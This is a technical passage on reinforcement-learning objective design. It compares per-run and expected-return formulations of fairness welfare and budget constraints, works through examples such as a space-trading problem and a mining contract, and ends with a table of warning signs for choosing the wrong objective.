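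Which position is right depends on the users. If the same two people use the system every day and a good day makes up for a bad one, the designer should apply the welfare function to each user's average return across days. After a year of independent daily coin tosses, each user has close to half of the total, and the expected Nash welfare of their average daily returns is 0.499. Equal shares every day would give each of them only 0.4. If each run serves different people, or if a bad run does lasting damage, nobody receives the average, and the designer should apply the welfare function to each run. If the users value an equal chance for its own sake, the designer should apply it to expected returns.

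Some papers mix the two formulations. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the Gini welfare of expected returns, but justify giving the agent memory with an argument about a single run. In their example, two users have so far received (10, 0), and the agent can add (0, 10) or (5, 5). Adding (5, 5) seems fairer if only future rewards count. When past rewards are included, adding (0, 10) is better because it brings the totals to (10, 10) rather than (15, 5).

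This reasoning is sound for fairness within a run. But the paper's objective is a form of SER, so memory can't help if the agent may randomise, as Siddique and colleagues also prove in their 2020 paper. The 2026 paper's proposition about the benefit of memory shows only that some policy with memory scores at least as high as every stationary one. That is true by definition, because stationary policies are a special case of policies with memory.

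The 2026 paper also wrongly describes Fan and colleagues' method as using the scalarised expected return, when it uses the opposite formulation. A designer who borrows a fairness method should therefore check its equations rather than rely on the label.

The position matters in one of the 2026 paper's test problems, where an agent manages two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat, and fairness means keeping both populations healthy. If the otters die out in half of the runs and the abalone in the other half, the expected populations may look balanced, but the one real ecosystem loses a species either way. This goal calls for optimising welfare within each run, whereas Siddique and colleagues optimise the welfare of expected returns.

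### Keeping to a budget

A limit can apply to the average, to every run, or to the total over a fixed period. These requirements can lead to very different policies.

In Ding and colleagues' space-trading problem, the best deterministic policy succeeds 90% of the time, above the 88% threshold, and takes 14.5 units on average. A single trip either succeeds or fails, so if the threshold has to hold on every run, every trip must succeed. Only the slow route in both directions guarantees this, and it takes 22 units.

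An average can be even more misleading when the goal is to meet a time limit. Suppose the trader has a deadline of 15 units. The policy that averages 14.5 units misses the deadline on 90% of trips, because a successful trip takes 6 units out and 10 units back, 16 in all. It meets the deadline only on failed trips, which end after 1 unit and pull the average below 15.

This difference explains why Mutti and colleagues' claim that the number of trials doesn't matter under linear constraints covers only constraints on the expected occupancy d^π. In the proof, they restrict both the finite-trials and the infinite-trials problem to policies with λ · d^π ≤ c. Because the reward is linear, each of these policies has the same score in both problems. The proof does not constrain d̂_n, the occupancy in the trials that actually take place.

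To make the limit apply to every run, the designer can put it in the utility:

F(d) = r · d if λ · d ≤ c, and −∞ otherwise.

This function is concave but not linear, so the proof no longer applies. J_∞ applies the limit only to the expected occupancy, while J_1 is −∞ if a run has any chance of exceeding it. The agent may also need to remember how much it has spent.

If no policy can guarantee the limit, the designer can instead cap the probability of exceeding it, say at 5%. This probability is the average over runs of a score that is 1 if the run exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. Once the state includes the amount spent so far, the cap is a linear constraint on the occupancies, and a linear programme can find the best policy, although the larger state space may require a lot of computation.

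A limit on expected cost doesn't ensure that the total stays within budget, even over many runs. Suppose a department has a yearly budget of 25,000 for 250 independent runs, and the designer limits the expected cost to 100 per run. If the best policy has an expected cost of exactly 100, the total will exceed the budget in about half of all years. J_n doesn't converge to J_∞ here because the utility jumps at the limit. A small margin greatly reduces the risk. If the cost of a run has a standard deviation of 30, the total has a standard deviation of about 474, and lowering the expected cost to 96 per run reduces the chance of overspending to about 2%.

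Some limits should carry a penalty instead of being absolute. Vamplew and colleagues describe a mining company that pays a penalty and loses some of its reputation if it delivers less than it promised. Suppose it promises 100 units a year, each worth 1, and a breach reduces its utility by 50 in total. Ordinary mining always yields 100 units. A riskier plan yields 40 or 180 with equal probability. Its average yield of 110 is above the promised amount, so SER applies no penalty and gives the plan a score of 110. But the company would breach its contract in half of all years on average, so its average utility would be ½(40 − 50) + ½(180) = 85, less than the 100 from ordinary mining.

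The riskier plan is worthwhile only if the damage from a breach is less than 20. Since reputational damage is hard to estimate, Vamplew and colleagues propose learning a policy for each of several estimates and letting the managers choose.

### How to detect a wrong choice

The designer can estimate both objectives from the same evaluation runs. For J_1, she scores each run separately and averages the scores, and for J_∞, she scores the average occupancy of all the runs. If she plans to pool n runs, she can divide the evaluation runs into groups of n and score each group's average occupancy.

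For a concave utility, a large difference between J_∞ and J_n means that the policy's high J_∞ depends on averaging that won't happen in deployment. If the policy maximises J_∞, a small difference limits the designer's possible loss.

Comparing one policy's scores on J_1 and J_∞ can't reveal the opposite mistake. The robot that visits both rooms scores 1.26 on each, but it is a poor choice for a designer who pools 100 runs. To notice this, she also needs the highest J_∞ that any policy can achieve, which is 1.41 here. The concave programme can compute this maximum in problems of moderate size. For a concave utility, no policy can exceed it for any n.

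| Mistake | Cost | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Using J_∞ when each run matters | Individual runs go badly while the average looks good | J_1 is well below J_∞ |
| Using J_1 when many runs are pooled | Each run gives up performance to be balanced by itself, and planning is harder | J_n is well below the highest achievable J_∞ |
| Ignoring shared shocks | Whole batches fail together | Scores fall when all runs in a batch share a shock |
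| Limiting the average when every run has a limit | Many runs exceed the limit | The share of runs over the limit is high |
| Using ESR when people value equal chances | The policy may always favour the same person | One user's expected return is much lower than another's |

A policy's J_n can be low relative to the highest J_∞ even if the designer made no mistake, because that maximum may be unreachable with the number of runs available. In the two-room example, no plan reaches 1.41 with a single robot. The gap between the two values is the most she could gain from a better policy, so she can use it to judge whether searching for one is worth the effort.
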